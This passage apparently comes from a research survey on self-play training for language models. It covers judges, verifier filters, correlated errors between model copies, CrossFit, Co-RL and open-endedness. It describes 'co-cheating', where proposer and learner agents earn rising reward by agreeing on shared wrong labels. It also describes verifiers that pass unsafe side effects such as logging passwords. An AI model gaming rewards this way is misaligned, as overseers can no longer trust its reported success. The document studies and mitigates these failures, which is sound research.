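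Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, try to keep the judge useful by training it too. The proposer and learner start from the same Qwen3 base model. The judge is a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the method does not quite amount to a model judging itself. The proposer earns more when the judge gives the learner low scores, and the learner earns more when its scores are high. The judge then trains on pairs of answers to the same task, with the loss

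$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $y^+$ is supposed to be the better answer, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If the judge picked the better answer itself, it would only reinforce its own opinions, so Chu and colleagues rely on how each answer came about. In one kind of pair, the learner's answer counts as better than the proposer's, because only the learner has trained to answer well. In the other, the model splits the task into parts, answers each and combines the results, and this counts as better than the learner's direct answer.

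Both rules are plausible but can be wrong. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, excluding ties. It preferred the learner's answer over the proposer's 88% of the time in the first round, but about 66% of the time later. It preferred the combined answer 21% of the time at first, so most of those early labels were wrong. That figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

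| Version, 4B model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero improved for ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same comparison. Training the judge helped, especially on open-ended tasks, but the fixed judge accounts for more than half of the improvement in both columns. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from an outside model that had learned from people's preferences before the loop started. The open-ended benchmarks also use language models as judges, so they could reward some of the same qualities that the learner was trained to produce.

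### Filtering tasks or grounding the reward

A verifier can be used to filter the tasks that enter the training set and to reward attempts at them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated these two uses in a version of Absolute Zero's task of predicting a Python program's output. As in the original, the filter accepted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The learner's reward depended either on the real output or on the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earned more when the learner failed, judged against either the real output or the proposer's own stated output.

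A repeat of the experiment used a tiny language with 15 arithmetic and logical operations, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the accuracy after training.

| Filter | Learner's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
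| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Real output | Proposer's claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, training was stable with the filter and unstable without it. With the filter, even a learner that never saw a correct output did almost as well as one that did. A likely reason is that right answers match each other, while wrong ones tend to differ. If three of the 16 attempts are right and the other 13 all differ, each right answer gets a reward of 3/16 and each wrong one gets 1/16, so right answers are rewarded more even though most attempts are wrong. In the shirt problem, by contrast, the wrong answers match.

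Without the filter, the training set filled up with programs that crash or have no definite output, such as those that print a collection in an unpredictable order. A learner rewarded for agreement can get full reward on these programs by always giving the same answer, whatever it is. Rewarding answers that match the real output doesn't help in Python, because the recorded output of many of these programs depends partly on chance.

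Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the filter. Their results support this for Python but not for the tiny language, where unfiltered learners rewarded for the real output stayed close to the untrained level and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. Pu and colleagues explain that the tiny language already excludes the ambiguous programs that the filter would remove. The choice of reward therefore still matters when tasks have definite answers, and the filter matters most when the environment can produce tasks without them.

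When the learner was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter, training collapsed faster with a proposer that used real outputs than with one that used its own claims. Pu and colleagues think the first proposer's cleaner, better-structured programs helped the learner settle on the same wrong answers. Better checking in one role can therefore do harm if the other role has none.

Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice from test scores alone. When the filter let through 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between agreement and real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy stayed at 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of them, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. The damage was more visible when the 5% leak was introduced after 150 steps with a strict filter. Accuracy after 500 steps was then 48%, compared with 69% when the filter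 stayed strict.

A filter does not by itself make majority voting safe. The filter in this experiment runs the program, which brings in information from outside the model, whereas R-Zero's filter uses the Solver's own votes and can't separate hard problems from ones with no answer. The strict filter also didn't keep the tasks fresh. By the end of one stable run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training set, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

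### What "without human supervision" means

Claims of training "without human supervision" or "from zero data" usually mean that nobody wrote the individual tasks, demonstrated solutions or marked the answers during self-play. People still contributed in other ways:

| Method | What self-play replaced | What people still provided |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf and colleagues | Solutions and most specifications | Problems behind the 274 starting specifications, and the proof checker |
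| Wei and colleagues | Bug reports and instructions for running tests | Repositories with their code, history and tests |
| *Search Self-play* | Questions | The list of answers, the search engine and its documents |
| *R-Zero* | Problems and answers | A prompt that asks for new competition problems, and rules for voting and filtering |
| Chu and colleagues | Tasks and comparisons of answers during the loop | Preferences from the judge's earlier training |

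All of these models had also trained on huge amounts of human text before self-play began. A base model that has trained on many worked solutions can write and solve mathematics problems without being given any more, so "zero data" means no additional data. This also applies to Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues describe as self-play without external data. Chu and colleagues used human-made tests to select the final model, though not as training examples. They ended each run when its average benchmark score began to fall and kept the best version.

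None of these verifiers checks whether an action is safe or appropriate. A repair can pass every test and also copy customers' passwords into a log file. A search agent would earn full marks for finding someone's home address if that was the listed answer. In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero compares only the apps the task involves, so an agent could create the right playlist, delete messages in another app and still count as successful. A proof checker would catch such side effects only if the specification ruled them out. Someone has to decide which actions are unacceptable and add checks for them, and a high success rate doesn't show that anyone has done so.

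## What changes when both agents are the same model

R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate from round to round. This may have happened because the proposer and learner came from the same model and made the same mistakes, or because voting is a poor check regardless of which model votes. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the second agent while keeping everything else the same, which few experiments do. EXIF replaced GPT-4o with Qwen as the explorer, but that changed the explorer's ability as well as its similarity to the learner.

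### Reasons to use a copy

The main attraction of a copy is that it removes the need for a stronger teacher, which the strongest models don't have anyway.

Task difficulty is also easier to judge when the proposer is a copy of the learner. If the proposer solves a task in half its attempts, the learner should solve it about half the time too. With shared weights this stays true throughout training, because every update changes both roles. A much stronger proposer can solve tasks that the learner would always fail, so its own success is a poor guide to what suits the learner. The advantage of a copy is modest, though, since most methods measure the learner's solve rate directly and could do so with any proposer.

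The third hope is that practice in one role helps in the other. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics questions in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*. Their proposer reads a passage from a large collection of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The learner makes several attempts at the question. The proposer gets a higher reward when fewer attempts match its answer, but no reward if 20% or fewer match, because its answer is then probably wrong.

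One version of the experiment used a single Qwen3-1.7B model for both roles. The other used two copies of that model, trained separately. The untrained model averaged 26.8% on six benchmarks, the single model reached 35.1%, and the pair of copies reached 38.3%, although the single model had started slightly ahead after a short preparatory stage of fine-tuning. So if practice in one role helped the other at all, the benefit was smaller than that of letting each copy specialise. This is one comparison on one small model, and the pair had twice as many weights to train. It also does not test pairing different models, since both copies began as the same one.

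### Copies make the same mistakes

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies have in common. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models. They split the error of attempt $k$ at question $j$, in powers of ten, into

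$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the further error that all its attempts at that question have in common, and $u_{jk}$ is the random remainder. Averaging many attempts removes only the remainder. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two attempts across questions, $N$ attempts are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For two attempts by the same model, $\rho$ was 0.906, so thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent estimates. In practice, a team of thirty copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. Letting the copies read and revise each other's answers for three rounds reduced the spread within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Agreement between copies after a discussion is therefore very weak evidence that they are right.

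Using different models helps less than one might expect. The correlation between two attempts by different models was still 0.591, so thirty such attempts are worth about 1.65 independent estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Two copies of the same model are the extreme case of this problem, which affects all pairs of models and may get worse as models improve.

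### A false belief about refunds

Suppose two copies of a model work with a shop's order system, and both usually assume that cancelling an order gets the customer a refund. In this shop, that is true only before the parcel ships. After that, the system still accepts the cancellation and displays "Request received", but the customer gets no refund until they return the goods.

If the proposer only asks what happens when a customer cancels a shipped order, the learner will mostly answer, wrongly, that the customer gets a refund. The two copies agree almost perfectly, but neither has checked the order system, so a majority vote would reinforce the mistake, as with the price of the shirt in R-Zero.

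An explorer could instead cancel a shipped order, check the customer's account, and see that no refund has arrived. If it then finds the return form and uses it to get the refund, its trajectory gives the learner information that neither copy had before.

The explorer might cancel an order, read "Request received", stop there and label the trajectory "Get a refund for this order". The learner would then imitate the mistake. Comparing final states, as Explorer-Zero does, would reinforce the mistake, because a learner that cancels and stops ends in the same state as the explorer and earns full reward, while one that obtains the refund through a return ends in a different state and fails.

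Other false beliefs may never come up. If both copies assume that a shipped order can't be cancelled, neither is likely to try to cancel one.

Acting therefore exposes a shared mistake only if the explorer tests the belief, sees a result that contradicts it, and uses that result in the task or the reward. A different model might know the shop's rule and disagree with the first, which would show that one of them is wrong, but someone would still have to check the account to find out which.

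### How agreement became misleading

*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in Dr. Zero, a self-play method for search agents. The proposer reads a source document and writes a question with a pseudo-label. The learner answers the question five times by searching, and later trains on it. If $k$ of the five answers match the pseudo-label, the proposer earns $(5-k)/4$, or nothing if none or all match.

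Suppose a document says that construction of a bridge began in 1928 and that the bridge opened in 1932, and the proposer gives 1928 as the year it opened. A learner that finds the right date never matches this label, so the proposer gets no reward. But a learner that has trained on the wrong date may repeat it when asked another question about the same document. A single match out of five then gives the proposer the full reward of 1, even though the label is wrong.

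Chen and colleagues use the term "co-cheating" for cases where the proposer and learner increasingly agree on shared errors, so reward rises but correctness does not. The term doesn't imply that the models intend to cheat.

To measure it, Chen and colleagues saved the document, the pseudo-label and the five answers behind each reward throughout three rounds of training. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from the document and judged the label and the answers against it. It left about 14% of cases unresolved for lack of evidence. Its judgements never influenced training.

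The main measure is false agreement $F$, the share of answers that match a wrong label. The opposite error is lost credit $L$, the share that are right but earn nothing because the label is wrong. If $A$ is the total share of matching answers and $T$ the share of correct ones, then

$$A - T = F - L$$

because answers that are correct and also match the label count towards both $A$ and $T$. Agreement overstates accuracy whenever false agreement exceeds lost credit. In the first round, false agreement was only 0.4% for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. By the third, it had reached 6.1% and 8.8%. On the larger model, the loop then recorded 75.2% agreement, while only 68.9% of the answers were correct.

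### Separating questions from feedback

One remedy is to check each label before training on it. Chen and colleagues had the same model answer each question three times with the document and three times without it. They kept a question only if the majority answer was the same both ways, and used that answer as the label. This helped a little, but six answers from one model can all contain the same error.

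Their main method, CrossFit, leaves the labels alone and changes who scores the questions:

1. A program assigns each source document permanently to group A or group B, along with every question written from it.
2. One extra copy of the learner trains only on questions from group A, and another only on questions from group B.
3. From the second round on, the copy trained on A answers new questions from B, and the copy trained on B answers those from A. Their answers determine the proposer's reward.
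4. The main learner still trains on questions from both groups.

In the bridge example, the copy that scores the next question about the bridge has never trained on the label 1928. It could still make that mistake for other reasons, but it can't have learned it from an earlier question about the same document.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the 4B model and the second for the 9B model. The last column is the average over seven question-answering benchmarks.

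| Training | False agreement in round 3 | Correct labels in round 3 | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 38.4% / 40.9% |
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% / 8.8% | 74.7% / 73.7% | 40.0% / 42.8% |
| Dr. Zero with repeated checking | 5.7% / 7.2% | 74.7% / 77.0% | 40.7% / 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 3.0% / 3.7% | 81.9% / 85.1% | 48.8% / 51.2% |
| CrossFit with repeated checking | 2.0% / 1.7% | 84.3% / 87.8% | 49.1% / 51.5% |

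CrossFit beat the ordinary loop by 8.8 and 8.4 points and improved on every benchmark. Repeated checking used even more compute but gained less than a point, so extra compute doesn't explain the improvement. The drop in false agreement, a few percentage points, also seems too small to explain it alone. Labels became 7 and 11 points more accurate, presumably because the proposer no longer earned rewards for questions with wrong answers, and the better labels may have helped the learner more directly. Agreement was lower with CrossFit than in the ordinary loop, so choosing between them by agreement alone would have favored the worse method.

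The ordinary loop and CrossFit also produced different questions. To remove that difference, Chen and colleagues had several versions of the learner answer the same 3,000 saved questions:

| Who answered the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The learner from the ordinary loop | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate copy trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate copy, with individual questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
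| A separate copy, with whole documents split | 0.4% | 0.1% |

This experiment provides the best evidence on the effect of using identical agents. Most of the co-cheating in it came from the learner's training history, not from both agents starting as the same model. All these learners started from the same weights, yet false agreement almost disappeared when the scoring copy had not trained on questions from the same document. The low figures in the first round support the same conclusion.

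The result may not carry over to loops without documents. In Dr. Zero, the proposer reads a source and the learner can search, so each has information from outside the model. In R-Zero, both depend entirely on what they learned before self-play, and splitting the questions would not remove an error that was there from the start. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors from earlier training remain possible. They didn't test a scoring model from another family, so it is unclear how much of the remaining false agreement such a model would remove.

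### Labels from another model

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) varies the model family. Two models answer existing mathematics problems without known answers, so the method has no proposer. Each model earns a reward when its answers match the other's majority vote. The paper compares this method with TTRL, in which a model learns from its own majority vote.

A test on 500 problems, run before any training, measured how often one model could correct another. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results with different partners.

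| Partner | Exactly one of the two is right | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, sampled again | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 1.8% |

A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the two models give the right one with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. A model that learns from its own vote ends up always right if it starts above 1/2 and always wrong if it starts below. Yang, Bian and colleagues prove that two models that learn from each other both end up right if

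$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1. For two exact copies, $p_A = p_B = p$ and the condition becomes $p > 1/2$, the same as for a model learning alone. If each copy has a 20% chance of giving the right answer about refunds, both will end up certain of the wrong one. A partner that is right 90% of the time would rescue them, since 0.2 + 0.9 is more than 1.

A partner that starts out right only 70% of the time would end up wrong, although it would have learned the right answer alone. If every combination of starting probabilities were equally common, models that learn from each other would produce no more right answers than models that learn alone. The method helps only if the model that is right tends to be more confident than the one that is wrong.

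In experiments with four language models, the average score on seven benchmarks was 44.0% before training, 47.9% with TTRL, and 49.8% when models from different families taught each other and one of them saw reworded problems. Two separately trained copies of the same model also did better than TTRL, but not as well as models from different families. The simplified model doesn't predict any benefit for exact copies. Random differences during training may have made the copies diverge, since by the end their majority votes agreed on only 79.8% of problems, compared with 68.4% for models from different families.

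About two thirds of the improvement came without a second model. The second model made a bigger difference to stability. By the end of one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 22 points higher on a mathematics benchmark when they taught each other than when each learned from its own votes, as in TTRL. TTRL's averages presumably come from before its performance collapsed. Mixed pairs still did better when Yang, Bian and colleagues gave TTRL the same total computing budget.

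### Less variety

Two copies of the same model can also run short of new things to practise. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by giving Qwen3-1.7B the first 80% of a question the proposer had written. By step 200 of training, the model completed 31% of such questions word for word if the proposer had worked without outside text, up from 22% at the start. With outside text, the figure was 12%. The proposer seems to have relied more on memorised questions when it had no text to work from. Removing the text lowered the 4B model's benchmark average from 51.2% to 46.2%. However, the two smallest models did slightly better without it, perhaps because they couldn't write correct answers to questions about difficult passages.

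Two studies found a similar loss of variety in agents that learn by editing text rather than by training weights. The agents rewrite skills, which are written instructions that an agent reads before it attempts a task.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) compared groups of five agents that could copy each other's skills with groups that could not. All the agents in a group used the same model. On an instruction-following test, access to peers raised scores by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for GLM-5.3-Flash at equal cost, and neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-OSS agents with access to peers used a third fewer tokens for learning, but by the end, all five skills in a group usually descended from a single early revision, compared with almost five separate revisions when the agents worked alone.

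The agents copied good material but made poor use of it. In a simpler game, where agents had to find the best of 25 options, 93% of the options that a smaller GPT-OSS model copied were better than any it had found itself. Yet the groups then tried fewer options and earned about half as much reward per token as agents working alone. The information was usable, since a simple statistical rule benefited from observing peers in the same game. Jha and colleagues didn't test groups of different models, which might lose variety in the same way if they copied as much.

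In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly try to improve expert-written skills without any task, test run or judgement to guide them. After thirty rounds, the average success rate of agents using the skills had fallen from 40.2% to 25.7%.

To find out what had been lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. Rewriting preserved 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. For example, a note that shipped orders need a return before a refund would probably be lost. Restoring the lost points that the model would not have written itself recovered 8.8 percentage points of the success rate, twice as much as restoring the other lost points.

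This experiment shows how a model's own assumptions can replace outside knowledge when nothing checks the result. It can't establish whether using the same model throughout caused this, because no skill passed from one model to another.

### Is identity or weak checking to blame?

Using the same model in both roles does not by itself cause failure. It worked in Absolute Zero and in Wei and colleagues' software-repair method, both of which use a program to check the answers.

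CrossFit and *Co-RL* still reward agreement, yet both did better after changing only whose answers counted, so weak checking isn't the whole explanation either. Shared errors do the most damage when agreement is the only check, and they can come from recent training as well as from a common origin. *False Frontiers* suggests that recent training matters more, at least when the proposer writes from documents.

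A direct test would pair a learner with an explorer that is either its copy or an equally capable model from another family. Each pair would train once with a program checking the results and once with only the agents' agreement as the check. If weak checking is the main cause, the choice of explorer should matter much less when a program checks the results. No one seems to have run this experiment.

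Even a perfect verifier can score only the tasks it is given. If neither copy ever opens the return form, the learner can pass every check and still be unable to get a customer a refund.

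## Whether the loop leads to open-ended skill acquisition

Two copies of a model can get better at every task they set each other and still run out of new things to learn. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and learnable. Nobody seems to have shown that a pair of language-model agents can do this, and most experiments stop after a few rounds. The evidence therefore has to come from separate tests of what such a loop would need.

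### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which could be tasks, skills or successive versions of an agent. The observer has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ and tries to predict a later one, $X_T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error of that prediction. The system is novel if

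$$\forall t,\; \forall T>t,\; \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

So however much the observer has seen, an even less predictable artifact always comes later. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\; \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions. The observer also chooses how to measure prediction error, which determines what counts as interesting.

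The successive versions of AlphaZero can be treated as artifacts. Human experts can learn from the moves of earlier versions, but later versions still surprise them. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended for this reason, and they classify the later self-play programs for chess and shogi the same way. However, all of AlphaGo's discoveries concern one game, and a version that played perfectly would have nothing left to discover.

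A random-number generator is not open-ended. If it always draws from the same range, an observer can learn how often each number comes up, but later numbers are then no harder to predict than the next one. If the range changes at random, the output stays surprising, but past numbers don't help the observer predict it.

Suppose the artifact for an agent in Crafter is the list of achievements that each version can reach. The list can grow at most 22 times, so the agent is open-ended only up to some time horizon. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, in the same way. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. A huge number of tasks therefore isn't enough to sustain novelty if many of them are variations on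 the same thing.

### Five premises

The argument that self-play can produce open-ended skill acquisition needs all of these to be true for as long as the loop runs:

1. New feasible tasks keep appearing.
2. The tasks stay learnable for the current learner.
3. The verifier reliably separates success from failure.
4. The learner keeps its old skills while it adds new ones.
5. The skills transfer to tasks outside the loop.

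A stream of tasks could meet the formal definition without the learner gaining anything, so the argument also needs reliable checks, accumulation and transfer. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey self-improving systems in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find that such systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

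### Running out of new tasks

Researchers were trying to automate the supply of tasks long before language models could write them. PowerPlay, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 2010s, continually searches for the simplest problem that its solver can't yet solve. POET, from 2019, trains many agents at once, each on its own terrain. It makes small random changes to the terrains and periodically moves agents between them. As Hughes and colleagues explain, an agent can learn a skill on one terrain that later helps it cross another, and some agents learned to cross terrains that they couldn't have mastered through direct training. But a fixed set of parameters describes every terrain, so POET would have to stop once its agents could cross every terrain those parameters can describe.

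*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how a proposer that samples from its own most likely outputs tends to write clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. Acting in an environment doesn't necessarily fix this. Liu, Belli and colleagues expected Explorer-Zero's proposer to explore further as the learner improved, but fewer of its AppWorld tasks involved more than one app by the end.

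Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, tackle the problem with a growing library. The proposer and learner start from the same model. A skill in the library is a package of rules, hints and examples for writing one type of task, along with a program that checks whether a task is well formed. Each round works as follows:

1. The proposer writes some tasks with the help of a skill from the library and others without one.
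2. The system discards invalid tasks and rewards the proposer for the rest, with the highest reward when the learner succeeds half the time.
3. The learner trains on the best tasks from both groups, half from each.
4. A copy of the original model turns promising tasks from the free group into new skills. The system also revises skills that produce invalid tasks and retires those whose tasks have become too easy.

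Huang and colleagues tested this on tool calling, where a model has to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. They compared it with ordinary self-play, which has the filters but no library.

| Model | Before | Ordinary self-play | Skill Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
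| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2 | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The very large gains on the Ministral models came mostly from fixing their failure to write calls in the required format. The other models gained 2.8 to 6.5 points. On logic puzzles, ordinary self-play couldn't produce valid tasks, while Skill Self-Play improved all five models by 1.0 to 12.0 points. However, models that started out weak still solved almost none of the largest puzzles.

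The model added about 20 skills to the library each round, and by the end 86 skills had produced at least one usable task. Some produced far more tasks than others, so the variety was equivalent to about 46 equally used skills. Updating the library seems to matter, because Qwen3-4B scored 64.4 with a library that never changed, barely better than with no library.

Huang and colleagues describe the method as "truly open-ended", but the experiment lasted only five rounds. Ordinary self-play levelled off early while Skill Self-Play improved more steadily, which is encouraging but doesn't show what would happen after fifty rounds. The skills are also recipes for generating tasks, and all 86 in the tool-calling experiment generate function-calling tasks, so a learner could practise with every one without acquiring 86 separate abilities.

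### Tasks that stop teaching

New tasks are useful only while the learner can still learn from them. In Skill Self-Play, the learner solved about 57% of the accepted tasks from the library, compared with 70% of the accepted tasks in ordinary self-play. The proposer's reward was highest at a 50% solve rate in both cases, so a difficulty reward doesn't reliably keep tasks at the intended level.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran *R-Zero* for 15 rounds, much longer than the original experiment. Accuracy peaked at round 4, stayed roughly level for a few rounds, and began a clear decline at round 9. To detect this early, they train a small language model on each round's questions and answers and measure how well it predicts the next round's:

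$$C_t = \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}_{t-1}$ is the average prediction error of the small model trained on the previous round. A $C_t$ near zero means the new round contains little that the previous one didn't. In the *R-Zero* run, $C_t$ reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

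This measure is closer to novelty than to learnability. Wang and colleagues prove that, with an ideal small model, it equals the difference between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in their randomness. A proposer that started adding random digits to its questions would therefore raise $C_t$ without adding anything to learn. Their method also gives extra weight to unfamiliar examples and stops training when $C_t$ stays low for two rounds, which avoids the decline but doesn't sustain the improvement.

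### Checks that drift

Co-cheating grew over three rounds of search training, which suggests that a longer loop has more time to exploit a weak verifier. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that had to infer from each conversation what a good answer required and then grade the answer without an external standard. Its grading got worse during training even on a fixed set of answers, so the decline came from changes in the model's grading criteria.

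Skill Self-Play is only partly protected against errors the two copies share. Its logic puzzles have an exact checker, but a tool-call task enters the training set only if the most common of the learner's ten answers matches the proposer's. Programs check the form of the task, but two copies that misunderstand a function in the same way could still agree on a wrong call. The matching rule also excludes tasks the learner usually gets wrong, which probably helps explain why the accepted tasks were easier than intended.

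Proof checkers and program execution don't drift, so checking can probably stay reliable over a long run in mathematics and much of programming. For essays, advice and most customer service, nobody has shown a check that stays reliable while a model trains against it for a long time.

### Keeping what the agents learn

A model can lose old skills as it learns new ones. In GASP, for example, later versions of the learner often failed contest problems that earlier versions had solved. Agents that store skills as written notes avoid this kind of forgetting because their weights don't change, but their notes can become wrong or too specific.

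*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tracked such agents across 800 ALFWorld tasks that the same models had failed three times without notes. The agents learned to solve some of these tasks but didn't show lasting improvement on tasks kept aside for testing. One model levelled off and another got worse. The notes evidently recorded how to fix particular failures more than how to do housework in general.

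*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) reports a better result over more than 1,000 software tasks. Its method, VALVE, accepts changes to an agent's written skills only after a validation test. Three models finished an average of 14.9 points above their starting level, close to their average peak gain of 16.5. Without the test, the drops from earlier peaks were four times as large and the skill collection grew to eleven times the size. Agents therefore seem able to accumulate skills over a long run if something checks each addition. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that skills got worse over thirty rounds of rewriting without feedback. Software may be a favourable case, since a note about how one code base works can stay useful for many later tasks in it.

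### Transfer and thirty hours of play

An agent might accumulate hundreds of skills that work only in its training environment. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in *Learn2Play Bench* with 20 text games that have unfamiliar rules, such as one where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times and could keep notes. In half the games, the characters or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same. Agents sometimes learned more slowly in these games, especially those using weaker models, which suggests part of what they learned was tied to the details of one version.

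The agents also tended to stop exploring once they had a strategy that partly worked. The best human player reached a higher average peak than the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (84.3 against 80.1), and the top human players tried more varied strategies. However, the model scored better on average over all attempts (61.0 against 53.5). It seems to be weaker than people at finding the best strategy, but not at playing well overall.

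In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 separate copies of an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. A file described the agent as curious and easily bored, but nobody gave it a task or a score. Each copy ran for 30 hours. The island and the agent's context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

The agents climbed hills, built towers, drew figures with the cubes, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour on each of four tasks and compared it with 13 fresh copies that had no notes.

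| Task | After 30 hours of play | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents did worse than any fresh copy | Similar overall |

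Building more than two of these towers requires extra blocks, which an agent can make by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores didn't change. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if the thrower is in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, one agent took 19 minutes to complete the throwing task instead of one.

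But some notes were harmful or incomplete. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, which is false, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never reached one in 30 hours.

This is good evidence that undirected activity can produce skills that help with later tasks in the same world. It doesn't show that play is better than other uses of the time, because the comparison group had no experience of the island. A group that spent 30 hours on assigned tasks would have been a better comparison. The researchers also didn't test the agents in a different world.

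The activities also became more uniform in some runs. From hour 15 to the end, one agent used the same few objects to lay out a different pattern every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. The exact shapes were still new, but an observer interested in abilities would have predicted that the agent would lay out another pattern.

### Can a closed loop create information?

Even if all five premises look plausible, there is a more general objection: a model that trains only on its own output can't learn anything it didn't already contain. Let $X$ be the facts about the world that the model should learn, and let $Z_t$ be the model after round $t$. If the next model depends only on $Z_t$ and random numbers, the data-processing inequality applies:

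$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* calls such a loop information-closed.

Most of the loops that work well aren't closed in this sense. An explorer that cancels an order and then checks the customer's account brings in a fact from the environment. An independent verifier also brings in information, but a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.29 bits when the learner succeeds one time in twenty. A vote among the learner's own answers adds no outside information.

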